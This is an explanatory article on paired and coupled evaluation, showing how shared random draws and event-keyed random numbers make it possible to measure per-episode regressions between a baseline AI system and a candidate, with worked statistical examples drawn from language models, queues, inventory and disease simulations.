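# Paired and coupled evaluation for detecting per-episode regressions in AI systems

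## What it means for one episode to get worse

Paired evaluation runs two versions of an AI system on the same cases and compares their results case by case. Coupled evaluation also gives both versions the same random draws, so that neither has better luck. Developers use these designs when a new version has a higher average score and they want to know whether it still does worse somewhere. The statistical problem is older than AI, and medical researchers face it whenever they measure the same patients before and after a treatment.

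The baseline is the version now in use, and the candidate is the version proposed to replace it. An episode is one complete run of a system on one case, such as an answer to a prompt, an agent's attempt at a task, or a simulated drive.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of openly downloadable language models. Every update raised average accuracy, by between 4 and 29 percentage points. The smallest gain came from updating Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 answered "blue whale", which the benchmark counts as correct, and Qwen 3 answered "howler monkey". Qwen 3 also failed an arithmetic problem about a teacher's classes and a short programming task, both of which Qwen 2.5 got right. Sheng and Lu call such a case a negative flip. The word "flip" on its own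 means a change of score in either direction.

Both models used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). In theory, a model run this way has only one answer per prompt, so you can tell whether the episode got worse by comparing the two models' answers.

### Improvements minus regressions

With pass-or-fail scoring, every case falls into one of four cells. Here are invented results for 500 prompts:

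| | Candidate succeeds | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline succeeds | 310 (both succeed) | 25 (regressions) |
| Baseline fails | 45 (improvements) | 120 (both fail) |

The baseline succeeds on 335 prompts, the 310 shared successes plus the 25 regressions. The candidate succeeds on 355, the same 310 plus the 45 improvements. The shared successes cancel in the difference between the totals, so the candidate is ahead by 45 − 25 = 20 prompts, or 4 percentage points.

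In any such table, the difference in accuracy is improvements minus regressions, divided by the number of cases. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, write it with the sign reversed, as (b − c)/N, where b is the number of regressions, c the number of improvements and N the number of cases, so a positive value means accuracy fell. Cases on which the two versions agree cancel out, so McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only b and c.

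A gain of 20 prompts could come from 20 improvements and no regressions, or from 145 improvements and 125 regressions. The overall accuracy figures would be the same in either case. Large opposing changes occur in practice. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3. By Cacioli's criterion for a change too large to be measurement noise, 306 questions improved and 254 deteriorated.

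Cacioli compares the share of ten runs that succeed, while Sheng and Lu compare single answers. The two comparisons measure different things when a system's behaviour is random.

### Luck on a fixed prompt

In ordinary use, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, and a sampler draws one at random. The draws come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number, the seed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, therefore writes a model's score as A(x, ε), a function of the question x and the seed ε. When only the seed changes, the score varies by chance, which Wang calls prediction noise. Scores also vary between questions because some are harder, which Wang calls data noise.

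"It got worse on this prompt" can mean two things. A prompt-level regression is a fall in the probability of success on that prompt, or in the expected score if scores are graded. An episode-level regression is an episode in which the candidate does worse than the baseline does, or would have done, under the same conditions.

A model's answer to a question can flip without a change in its success rate, or vice versa. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Cacioli compared single greedy answers with success rates over ten sampled runs. Of 329 questions whose greedy answer flipped, 83 showed no reliable change in success rate. Of 425 questions whose success rate did reliably change, 179 had no flip. Some of this mismatch presumably arises because greedy decoding and sampling are different ways of running the model. Still, a quarter of flips is a high error rate for judging whether the model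 has become less likely to succeed.

### One prompt, 0.6 against 0.7

Suppose the baseline succeeds on a prompt with probability 0.6 and the candidate with probability 0.7. The candidate is better, so there is no prompt-level regression. How often does an individual episode get worse?

The two success probabilities don't determine the rate of regressions, because each is a marginal distribution, which describes one system's outcomes alone. The rate depends on the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each pair of outcomes in the two-by-two table. A coupling is a rule for joining the randomness of two runs without changing either run's own distribution. Roch's textbook chapter *Coupling* (2023) and the lecture notes for Durham University's *Stochastic Processes* (2021) both introduce the idea with two success probabilities like these.

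A baseline that succeeds 60% of the time and a candidate that succeeds 70% of the time can be coupled so that there are no regressions. Both systems share a random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The baseline succeeds when U is at most 0.6, and the candidate succeeds when U is at most 0.7. Both therefore succeed when U is at most 0.6, only the candidate succeeds when U is above 0.6 and at most 0.7, and both fail when U is above 0.7.

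If each system gets its own independent draw, the probabilities multiply. The baseline succeeds and the candidate fails with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the reverse happens with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

The worst joining keeps the baseline as it was and has the candidate use 1 − U in place of U. Since 1 − U is spread as evenly as U, the candidate still succeeds 70% of the time, but now when U is at least 0.3. Only the baseline succeeds when U is below 0.3, and only the candidate succeeds when U is above 0.6. Colonius (2015), in *An invitation to coupling and copulas*, describes sharing U and pairing U with 1 − U as the two extremes of dependence.

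| | Better system never loses | Independent draws | Worst joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| Regression | 0% | 18% | 30% |
| Improvement | 10% | 28% | 40% |
| Both fail | 30% | 12% | 0% |

Improvements exceed regressions by 10 points in every column, as they must. Someone who knew both success probabilities exactly, from unlimited data, would have no grounds for choosing between the columns. Mixtures of the joinings produce every regression rate from 0% to 30%, and nothing outside that range is possible, by the general bounds that Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives. (Denominators need care when comparing such figures with published ones. Sheng and Lu divide by the baseline's successes only, which would turn 18% into 30% and 30% into 50%.)

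A better candidate can still show a regression rate of 18%. Even a baseline that succeeds 60% of the time, compared with itself using independent draws, will "regress" in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of pairs and "improve" in another 24%. Evaluators call this an A/A comparison, and it shows how many differences arise from noise alone. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar idea. An evaluator unknowingly given two identical copies of a model will see their answers differ in correctness on some prompts. These disagreements vanish when both copies use the same draws.

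Colonius holds that there is no principled way to relate outcomes observed under different conditions, because they never occur within the same trial, and that the choice of a coupling is "somewhat arbitrary". When the evaluator controls the random draws, as in a simulator, the evaluator chooses the coupling, and the regression rate describes the two systems under that coupling.

The usual choice is common random numbers, where both systems receive the same random draws. This does not guarantee the first column. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the first column results when a model can give only one of two single-token answers and any draw that selected a token would still select it if the token gained probability. A long answer takes hundreds of draws, and a draw that helps one model can hurt the other. When the models in their experiments were very different, the models' scores under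 shared draws had essentially zero correlation, and sharing made no practical difference.

### Four claims about a better version

A developer who reports that a candidate "did not regress" may mean any of these, in order of increasing strength:

1. Its average score is at least as high.
2. Its distribution of scores is at least as good.
3. No prompt has a lower success probability than before.
4. No realised episode went worse than it would have gone under the baseline.

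When scores are graded, a candidate can have a higher average than the baseline without having a better distribution. Suppose the baseline always earns 6 points out of 10, while the candidate earns 10 points 80% of the time and 0 otherwise. The average rises from 6 to 8, but the chance of scoring above 5 falls from 100% to 80%. Requiring stochastic dominance rules out such cases. The candidate dominates if, for every threshold, it is at least as likely as the baseline to exceed it. With pass-or-fail scores, the only threshold that matters is the one between failing and passing, so the candidate dominates exactly when its success probability is at least as high as the baseline's.

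A better distribution over all prompts can still leave some prompts worse off. Let two prompts be equally common, and let the baseline succeed with probability 0.9 on one and 0.3 on the other. A candidate that succeeds with probability 0.7 on both lifts the overall rate from 0.6 to 0.7, and anyone who mostly sends the first prompt has lost by the update. Cacioli found something of this kind by subject: Qwen 3 gained in economics, physics and psychology and lost ground in law. (For graded scores, the claim about prompts is stronger than the claim about the pooled distribution only if it asks for dominance on each prompt, and not just for an average as high.)

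A candidate can be better on a prompt and still do worse on some episodes, up to 30% of them in the 0.6 and 0.7 example. But if the candidate never loses an episode, whatever the draws, it cannot have a lower success probability on any prompt. By a theorem, a dominating system never loses under at least one coupling, but that coupling need not be the one that governed the episodes in question.

### What pairing settles and what needs shared draws

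Claims about the average and the overall distribution depend only on each version's marginal distribution of scores, so an evaluator could test them by running the two versions on separate random samples of prompts. Pairing, which runs both versions on the same prompts, makes the comparison more precise. Wang gives the example of one candidate who scored 50% on this year's exam and another who scored 60% on last year's. Last year's exam may simply have been easier, whereas the same gap on the same exam would be stronger evidence of a difference in ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that typical models must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual significance threshold without pairing, and by about 8 points with it. Averaging over repeated runs as well lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

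Testing the claim that no prompt got worse requires pairing, because both versions must run on the same prompt. Each version must also run many times on each prompt, because one success and one failure are weak evidence about the two success probabilities. The runs don't need to share randomness, because each success probability is a marginal that depends on only one version, and independent runs can estimate it.

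For the claim about realised episodes, pairing on prompts is enough only if the systems are deterministic. If they behave randomly, the evaluator must also couple their random draws. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that coupling changes the joint distribution of the models' outputs but not the marginals. Sharing a seed therefore cannot make any of the three weaker claims true or false, though it can change how many runs an evaluator needs to check them.

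Sometimes the two versions have no seed to share. Kallus gives the example of an A/B test, an experiment that shows each user either the old or the new version of a product at random. Suppose half of the users click under each version. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who would not have clicked under the old version and lost every user who would have. The average effect is zero in both cases, but the share of users harmed could be anywhere from none to half, because each user saw only one version. Statisticians call this share "not identified", meaning that the distribution of the observable data does not determine it, so adding more users to the experiment would not help.

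## Why sharing random numbers sharpens a comparison

When both versions run in a simulator or test harness, giving them the same random draws can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to measure the average difference between their scores.

### The variance of a difference

Let X be the candidate's score in one run and Y the baseline's. The expected difference is E[X − Y] = E[X] − E[Y]. Each term on the right depends on only one system, so the expected difference is the same under every coupling.

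The variance of the difference does depend on the coupling. Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. Write μ and ν for the means of X and Y. The distance of X − Y from its own mean is (X − μ) − (Y − ν), and its square is (X − μ)² + (Y − ν)² − 2(X − μ)(Y − ν). Averaging each term gives

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of the product (X − μ)(Y − ν). It is positive when the two systems tend to have their good runs together, and negative when one tends to do well as the other does badly. Independent draws make it zero. Glasserman and Yao (1992) point out in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* that the systems fix the two variances, and the evaluator controls only the covariance. Sharing draws reduces the variance of the difference only if the covariance is positive, and increases it if the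 covariance is negative.

In the earlier example, the baseline succeeds with probability 0.6 and the candidate with probability 0.7. A pass-or-fail score with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the variances are 0.24 and 0.21, which add up to 0.45. The covariance is the probability that both succeed minus 0.42 (0.6 × 0.7).

| | Better system never loses | Independent draws | Worst joining |
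|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that both succeed | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Covariance | 0.18 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Pairs of runs for a standard error of 2.5 points | 144 | 720 | 1,104 |

The standard error, √(variance / number of pairs), is the typical size of the error in the estimated difference. The true difference is 10 points in every column. With the best coupling, an evaluator can measure it to the same precision using a fifth of the runs that independent draws require.

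For pass-or-fail scores, the variance of the difference equals the share of pairs that flip minus the square of the expected difference. The three couplings produce flips in 10%, 46% and 70% of pairs, and subtracting 0.1² = 0.01 gives the variances in the table. The coupling with the fewest regressions therefore also needs the fewest pairs to estimate the average difference to a given precision.

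Pairing on prompts also helps, even with independent seeds, because a hard prompt tends to be hard for both versions, which makes the covariance positive. Sharing draws can then remove some of the noise that remains on each prompt. Researchers also use the identity in training. *FlowCred* (2026), which studies text-to-video models, compares the rewards of rival candidates on matched seeds for this reason.

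### What a correlation is worth in runs

The correlation ρ between the two scores is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. If both scores have variance σ², their difference has variance 2σ² under independent draws and 2σ²(1 − ρ) under shared ones. The number of runs needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance, so r runs with shared draws give the same precision as r/(1 − ρ) runs with independent draws. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, calls r/(1 − ρ) the effective sample size.

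With a correlation of 0.9, 100 runs with shared draws are as precise as 1,000 independent ones. The confidence interval shrinks only to about a third of its width, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective number of runs. A correlation of 0.5 doubles the effective number of runs, while a correlation of −0.5 makes 100 runs only as precise as 67 independent ones.

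With unequal variances, the general formula is r(σ₁² + σ₀²)/(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀). If the candidate's scores have twice the standard deviation of the baseline's, a correlation of 0.9 gives a gain of 3.6, and even a perfect correlation gives only 5. Pairing also has a small drawback when seeds are few, because the evaluator estimates the noise from only one difference per seed. With five seeds per version, the usual 95% interval is about 20% wider than an unpaired one with the same standard error. This hardly matters if the correlation is high, but it makes pairing slightly worse than not pairing if the correlation is near zero.

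The more randomness two runs share, the higher their correlation can be. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured this for a small language model that used tools in a simulated back office, where tool calls failed at random. Runs in a group shared one pattern of faults, but the model's sampling was independent in each run. Sakib ran each of 16 tasks under eight fault patterns, eight times per pattern. The fault pattern explained 33% to 38% of the variance in reward before training and 44% to 53% after it.

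That fraction, λ, is also the correlation between two runs that share a fault pattern. Sharing the faults was therefore equivalent to doing 1/(1 − λ) times as many runs, which is between 1.5 and 2.1 times as many. Sakib's calculation compares two runs of the same model, and two different versions might respond less similarly to the same faults.

Sharing random numbers makes estimates of the difference between systems more precise, but not estimates of a single system's average. If λ is 0.4, eight runs under one fault pattern estimate the model's average reward only as precisely as 2.1 independent runs would, because an easy or hard pattern affects all eight. An evaluator who also wants each version's success rate should share draws within a pair and use new draws for the next pair. Sakib also constructed a case in which sharing reduced the variance of reward differences by 9% but more than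 doubled the variance of the training signal computed from them.

### When both systems respond in the same direction

The covariance cannot be negative if neither score ever falls as any draw increases. To prove this for a single draw U, let the scores be f(U) and g(U), and take a second, independent draw V. The differences f(U) − f(V) and g(U) − g(V) are both zero or more when U is larger than V, and both zero or less when U is smaller. Their product is therefore never negative, and its average is twice the covariance of f(U) and g(U). The result also holds for functions of many independent draws.

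Glasserman and Yao illustrate this monotone behaviour with a single-server queue. Each customer's service starts when they arrive or when the previous customer leaves, whichever is later, and they leave when it ends. If the fifth customer arrives at minute 20 and the fourth leaves at minute 23, the fifth customer's service starts at minute 23. A longer service can delay the departures that follow, but it can't make any of them earlier.

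Now suppose an analyst wants to compare this server with a faster one. The analyst gives both simulations the same arrivals and uses one random draw per customer to set the service time at both servers. A draw of 0.9 can stand for the 90th percentile of service times at each server, so a customer with a long job at one also has a long job at the other. Simulation researchers call this method inversion. When each system has only one random quantity and its score rises with that quantity, inversion from a shared draw gives the highest covariance of any coupling.

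Sharing random numbers can greatly reduce the amount of simulation a comparison needs. Heidelberger and Iglehart (1978), in *Comparing Stochastic Systems Using Regenerative Simulation with Common Random Numbers*, calculated the effect for pairs of queues with limited capacity. Sharing draws reduced the variance to between 3% and 15% of its level under independent draws, so independent draws would need about 7 to 31 times as much simulation to reach the same precision.

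The pattern can fail when one queue serves two kinds of customer. If customers of the first kind arrive sooner, they delay the departures of the second kind, so the same draw can improve one measure and worsen the other. Glasserman and Yao advise checking what happens when events change order.

Glasserman and Yao also stress continuity, meaning that similar systems should produce similar results from the same draws. This matters for version updates because a candidate often differs only slightly from its baseline. Suppose the true difference shrinks to a tenth of its former size. With independent draws, the variance of the measured difference hardly changes, so detecting the smaller difference takes about a hundred times as many runs. Glasserman and Yao prove that with shared draws, and for systems that respond smoothly enough, the variance shrinks with the square of the change between versions,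 so the number of runs need not grow.

Pass-or-fail scores fall in between, since a tiny change can still turn a success into a failure. With the best coupling, comparing success rates of 0.60 and 0.61 takes about eleven times as many runs as comparing 0.6 and 0.7.

### An inventory rule that reverses the effect

Shared draws can make a comparison less precise, even in inventory problems, where it seems fair to test two stocking policies against the same customers. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, simulated a typical inventory model and found that shared draws produced a negative correlation between the policies' results, which raised the variance above that of independent sampling.

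Heidelberger and Iglehart had met a milder version of the problem and explained how it can arise. Many shops follow a rule with two numbers: when stock falls below s, order enough to bring it back up to S. Suppose one policy reorders below 6 and refills to 10, while the other reorders below 4 and refills to 12, and both hold 7 units. If customers buy one unit, both policies are left with 6. If customers buy two, stock falls to 5 under both, so the first policy refills to 10 while the second stays at 5. The extra sale leaves the first policy with 4 more units and the second with 1 fewer.

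In Heidelberger and Iglehart's six comparisons of such policies, sharing the demand reduced the variance by only about 3% to 4%, because these opposite responses cancelled most of the benefit.

Ehrlichman and Henderson (2008), in *Comparing Two Systems Using Gaussian Copulae*, give an even simpler example in which sharing draws increases the variance. One system succeeds when its draw is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the other when its draw is between 0.7 and 0.8. Each succeeds 10% of the time, but with a shared draw they never succeed together. The variance of the difference between their outcomes is 0.18 with independent draws and 0.20 with shared ones. A different coupling could make them succeed on the same runs and reduce the variance to zero, so the increase comes from how each system turns draws into outcomes.

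Even where sharing random numbers works well, another coupling may work better. In a second example from the same paper, with four random inputs per system, sharing cut the variance from 5.3 to 0.57, and a coupling found by numerical optimisation cut it to 0.28. But finding such a coupling takes extra work, while using common random numbers takes almost none.

The standard precaution is to give each random input its own stream of draws. Suppose two policies are tested in a simulated shop where one generator supplies both random demand and random delivery delays. If one policy orders more often, it uses more draws for delays, and from then on the two policies face different demand. With separate streams for demand and delays, a given day's demand can stay the same under both policies. Wright and Ramsay found that sharing all the separate streams between policies usually, but not always, reduced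 variance the most.

Separate streams would not help in the example with 7 units of stock, because demand is the only random input and both policies already face the same demand. The evaluator can check whether sharing random numbers adds variance by running a small pilot and comparing the variance of the paired differences with the sum of the two separate variances. If sharing does add variance, Heidelberger and Iglehart recommend independent runs.

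### Fixed scenarios in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) used shared random draws to search for good policies in a simulator. The simulator computed the next state from the current state, the chosen action and a random number supplied from outside.

Ng and Jordan's PEGASUS method draws a set of scenarios in advance, each consisting of a starting state and a list of random numbers, and tests every policy on the same set. Once the scenarios are fixed, a policy's average score over them is deterministic, so ordinary optimisation methods can be used to improve the policy. In a bicycle simulator with a goal one kilometre away, Ng and Jordan used only 30 scenarios. Over 500 test rides with the resulting policies, the longest distance ridden to the goal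 was about 1.07 km. Earlier researchers had reported typical distances of about 7 km in the same simulator.

Ng and Jordan also tested a simulator that turns draws into outcomes in a needlessly complicated way. In a small grid world, they picked a random integer between 1 and 1,000 for each combination of state and action, multiplied each draw by the corresponding integer, and kept only the fractional part. The result is still uniform between 0 and 1, so every outcome kept its probability, but the search found somewhat worse policies. This fits Glasserman and Yao's account, since scrambling the draws destroys any tendency of similar policies to respond alike.

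Reusing the same scenarios during a search also risks selecting a policy that merely suits those scenarios. Ng and Jordan constructed an extreme case with infinitely many policies, all with a true average of 0. For any finite set of scenarios, at least one of these policies scores a perfect 1 on all of them. In *Policy Search using Paired Comparisons*, Strens and Moore (2002) observed this kind of overfitting in their experiments with PEGASUS and found several ways to reduce it. They also found that paired tests could improve the search. A developer who picks a candidate using one set of seeds should therefore compare it with the baseline on new seeds.

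### Twenty-two seeds in a simulated economy

Sharma used paired seeds in a simulated economy where 100 households and a government learn by reinforcement learning. The baseline government could set taxes and spending, and the alternative could also pay every household a basic income. Sharma trained and evaluated both versions with the same 22 seeds and repeated the comparison for three government objectives.

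Results under the two versions were strongly correlated across seeds. The correlations for economic output (GDP) were between 0.917 and 0.993. Those for wealth inequality varied more, as the table shows. Inequality is measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every household has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one household owns nearly everything.

| Government's objective | Correlation across seeds | Estimated change in wealth Gini | Paired 95% interval | Unpaired 95% interval |
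|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise GDP | 0.681 | −0.024 | −0.054 to 0.006 | −0.075 to 0.027 |
| Reduce inequality | 0.910 | −0.034 | −0.049 to −0.019 | −0.081 to 0.013 |
| Both | 0.963 | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |

For the government that pursued both objectives, the unpaired interval is 4.6 times as wide as the paired one and includes zero. The paired analysis shows a clear reduction in inequality from basic income, while the unpaired analysis leaves it uncertain whether there was any. The ratio predicted by the r/(1 − ρ) formula is reasonably close, at 5.2. The formula also predicts a much smaller gain from pairing for the government that pursued only GDP, where even the paired interval includes zero.

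Both intervals in each row have the same point estimate because they come from the same 44 runs. The paired analysis takes the difference within each seed, while the unpaired analysis treats the two sets of results as unrelated. A separate experiment with independent seeds would have produced its own estimate, which in the last row could easily have been −0.01 or −0.07. The unpaired interval is still a fair guide to that experiment's precision, because sharing seeds does not change the spread of either version's results.

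Evaluators can lose the benefit of shared seeds by running a paired experiment and then analysing it as an unpaired one. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) warn that checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap is a weak test. A seed that puts one learning system in a difficult starting position does the same to the other, and a paired test can account for that.

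### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

Sharma's seeds controlled the randomness in the whole process, including the starting weights, the random events during training and the final evaluation. Each seed therefore produced two newly trained governments, and the average difference between them shows whether a change to the training recipe, adding basic income to the government's options, lowers inequality on average over training runs.

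A developer who compares a candidate with a baseline usually has two finished models, so the evaluation seed controls only what happens when those models run, such as token sampling or simulator events. With a thousand evaluation seeds, the developer can measure precisely whether this candidate scores below this baseline. To find out whether the new training recipe is better, the developer needs several training runs per recipe, however many evaluation seeds each model gets, because a second run with the same recipe might have produced a better or worse model.

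Sharing a training seed may also do less than expected to keep two networks similar. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network with the same data order and all other randomness fixed, but slightly altered the weights of one copy. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the copies diverge. The same change later had much less effect, and pre-trained networks were far more stable. Two training recipes differ by much more than one weight, so a shared seed doesn't guarantee that they will produce similar networks.

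Different networks can still earn similar scores, and Sharma's correlations show that a training seed can have a lasting effect on results. Sharma suggests that learning settles into one of a few tax regimes and that the seed largely determines which one. Consistent with this, governments trained from the same seed with and without basic income typically differed in average GDP by less than 15% of the variation across seeds. For wealth inequality, the figure was 50% to 70%. This evidence comes from one simulator and one policy change, so a team planning to share training seeds elsewhere should first measure the correlation for the score it cares about.

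## Keeping the random draws matched when two policies act differently

Two runs that start from the same seed get the same list of random numbers, but they may not use each number for the same event. If the whole program draws from one list in order, as in the simulated shop with a single generator, one extra draw in one run shifts all of that run's later draws.

### One extra tool call

Suppose an agent handles customer requests in a simulated back office, where a tool call fails whenever its random draw is below 0.25. The seed produces the draws 0.81, 0.47, 0.12 and 0.66. The baseline looks up an order, refunds it and opens a support ticket. The candidate does the same, but checks the stock before the refund. Neither retries a failed call.

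| Draw | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Looks up order: works | Looks up order: works |
| 0.47 | Issues refund: works | Checks stock: works |
| 0.12 | Opens ticket: fails | Issues refund: fails |
| 0.66 | (finished) | Opens ticket: works |

The stock check only moved the later calls one place down the list, which makes the candidate seem to have lost a refund and gained a ticket.

In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) found that their own benchmark, where learning systems assign electric vehicles to charging stations, drew random station failures from the same generator as the systems' own random choices. One learning system used up to 64 draws per learning step, while a policy that acted at random used one, so runs with the same seed could have different station failures. They compared 42 pairs of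 runs that had the same seed but different reward functions. The pattern of station failures differed in every pair, although the number of vehicles, which had its own seed, always matched.

Correcting the generator did not detectably change the conclusion of that comparison, but with only seven seeds per setting, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Language-model agents run into the same problem. The benchmark AgentCE-Bench draws all its tool failures from one random stream that the whole program shares. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved runs partway through and resumed them with the right seed but the wrong position in the stream. At a 20% failure rate, 20 of 24 resumed runs departed from the original, and none did when the position was also correct. The final grade never changed, because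 the scripted policy in this test retried failed calls, so checking only final grades would have missed the problem.

Mismatched draws can also carry over from one episode to the next. In the simulated scenes of *Knocked Off Course* (2026), a study of robot-control models, people walked differently depending on which episodes the program had run before. The researchers prevented this by resetting the random number generators at the start of each episode, using the scene and episode as the seed. Resetting keeps a mismatch from affecting later episodes, but an extra draw can still shift every draw after it in the same episode.

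### Why individual comparisons suffer most

Misaligned draws remove some or all of the precision that sharing draws should have added, and can even make the estimated average difference between two versions less precise than independent seeds would. They don't bias that estimate, since each run still receives properly random numbers.

Claims about individual cases are harder to support. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation of infection in two people. The program draws one number to decide whether person 1 becomes infected and, if so, a second number for the incubation time. It then draws a number for person 2.

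Without a vaccine, person 1 becomes infected, the program draws an incubation time, and person 2 gets the third random number. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program doesn't draw an incubation time, and person 2 gets the second number. Vaccinating person 1 can therefore change whether person 2 falls ill, even though nothing in the model connects them.

Asking what would have happened to person 2 if person 1 had been vaccinated requires holding person 2's random draws fixed. The program instead compares outcomes for person 2 under different draws. Buffalo and colleagues conclude that the effect on an individual is then ill-defined, even though the average over many runs is sound.

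Matched draws make it meaningful to compare the same individual across two runs. Suppose a vaccine lowers someone's risk of infection from 0.3 to 0.1, and the simulation infects them when their random draw is below their risk. If the draw is 0.2 in both runs, the vaccine prevents the infection, whereas with a draw of 0.05 they are infected either way. Matching the draws requires a property that Buffalo and colleagues call execution invariance, which means that an event that occurs in both runs gets the same random number in both, whatever happened earlier.

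Counting regressions in same-seed runs of AI systems also requires this property. If the draws stop matching early in each episode, the measured regression rate may be close to what independent draws would give, which was 18% in the earlier example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.7.

### Computing each draw from the event's name

In the back-office trace, giving each kind of random event its own stream would not help if all tool failures shared one, because the stock check is itself a tool call. *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry* instead describes code arranged so that the generator is in the same state at corresponding points of two runs. This takes careful work, and a later change to the code can undo it.

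A fixed list of random draws is enough to keep policies matched when they differ only in how far down the list they go. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) compares policies that generate several answers to a prompt and keep the best. Each trial puts a pool of stored answers in one random order, and every policy takes answers from the top, so a policy that takes eight gets the same first four as a policy that stops at four.

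For agents that can act in any order, Buffalo and colleagues recommend computing each random number from the identity of the event that needs it:

1. Name the event by what happens, to whom or to what, and which repetition it is, for example "refund, order 17, first attempt".
2. Turn the name into a number, called a key, with a hash function, which gives the same output whenever it gets the same input.
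3. Pass the seed and the key to a counter-based generator, and use the result as the event's draw.

An ordinary random number generator has an internal state that changes with every call, so each number depends on how many came before. A counter-based generator computes each number directly from a seed and a key. The same seed and key always give the same number, and different keys give numbers that behave like independent draws.

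```
function draw(seed, tool, resource, repetition):
    key = hash(tool, resource, repetition)
    return counter_based_generator(seed, key)   # between 0 and 1

function call_tool(tool, resource):
    count[tool, resource] += 1                  # starts at 0 in each episode
    if draw(seed, tool, resource, count[tool, resource]) < 0.25:
        return "error"
    return run(tool, resource)
```

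With this code, the stock check gets its own random number, and the first attempt to refund order 17 gets the same number in both runs, however many calls come before it. Speed is rarely an obstacle. Buffalo and colleagues cite benchmarks of two counter-based generators, in which Philox was about half as fast as a standard generator and Threefry was about 5% faster. Those figures exclude the time to compute the keys.

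If the names leave out the repetition, every retry of a failed call gets the same draw and fails again. If they include something the candidate's behaviour can change, such as the number of calls so far, the draws again stop matching when the two policies act differently.

Objects created during a run also need stable names. In a disease model that numbers people in order of birth, one extra birth renumbers everyone born later. Buffalo and colleagues suggest naming a child by its parent and its place among that parent's children. Similarly, a simulated back office could name a new ticket by the ID of the order it concerns rather than by a running count of tickets.

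A placebo run can expose mistakes. The evaluator adds an action that uses random numbers but should change nothing, such as a vaccine with zero efficacy or a stock check whose result the program discards. If anything else in the run changes, the draws are misaligned. (An unchanged run doesn't prove that they are aligned.)

*CivWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated worlds with many agents, shows the problem clearly. Its developers restarted worlds from saved points with and without edits, and only 13% of the saved turns compared were identical. Placebo runs still diverged less on average than runs with new seeds (0.116 against 0.259 on a normalised scale), although the two averages cover different sets of measurements.

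### Savings in three disease models

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, built matched draws into Starsim, a framework that simulates each person in a population separately. Their method uses ordinary random number generators, with a separate stream for each kind of decision. The program moves every stream to a fixed new position at each time step, and each person has a numbered slot that determines which number in the stream is theirs. To decide whether one person infects another, the program combines a number from each of them, so adding a third person doesn't change the pair's draw.

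Klein and colleagues compared this with a single central generator that started from the same seed in both scenarios. The savings below are therefore those from aligning the draws, beyond any from sharing a seed.

| Example | Condition | Outcome | Reduction in runs for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing severe bleeding after childbirth | 10% of mothers covered | Maternal deaths | 38-fold |
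| | 90% covered | Maternal deaths | 3-fold |
| Vaccination in an epidemic | 5% of people covered | Infections | More than 10-fold |
| | 90% covered | Infections | About 20% |
| Continuing a male circumcision programme against HIV | After 5 years | Infections averted | 24-fold |
| | After 20 years | Infections averted | 2.3-fold |
| | After 50 years | Infections averted | 1.4-fold |

The reduction is smaller when an intervention reaches more people or has more time to spread its effects. In the childbirth example, it was 14,000-fold at 10% coverage when the outcome was the number of births. The programme affects births only through the few mothers it saves, so nearly all the difference between two runs with a central generator was noise. An AI developer can expect a similar pattern, with the largest reductions when the candidate behaves like its baseline in most situations.

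Matching also removed some absurd results. In the childbirth model, people do not interact and the treatment can only help. Treatment always reduced maternal deaths with matched draws, but sometimes appeared not to with the central generator. In the HIV model, continuing the programme appeared to cause extra infections in many pairs of runs with the central generator, but in very few with matched draws.

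To use this method, developers may have to rebuild an existing model, and everyone who later adds a random decision to it must follow the method's rules. Two people born during a simulation can also end up in the same slot and receive the same draws, though more slots make this less likely.

### Tool faults in a simulated back office

Sakib used event keys to give an agent's runs the same pattern of tool faults. Each key contains the tool, the resource it acts on and the repeat count for that combination. A retry after a temporary failure therefore gets a fresh draw, but an outage blocks the same tool and resource for the rest of the episode.

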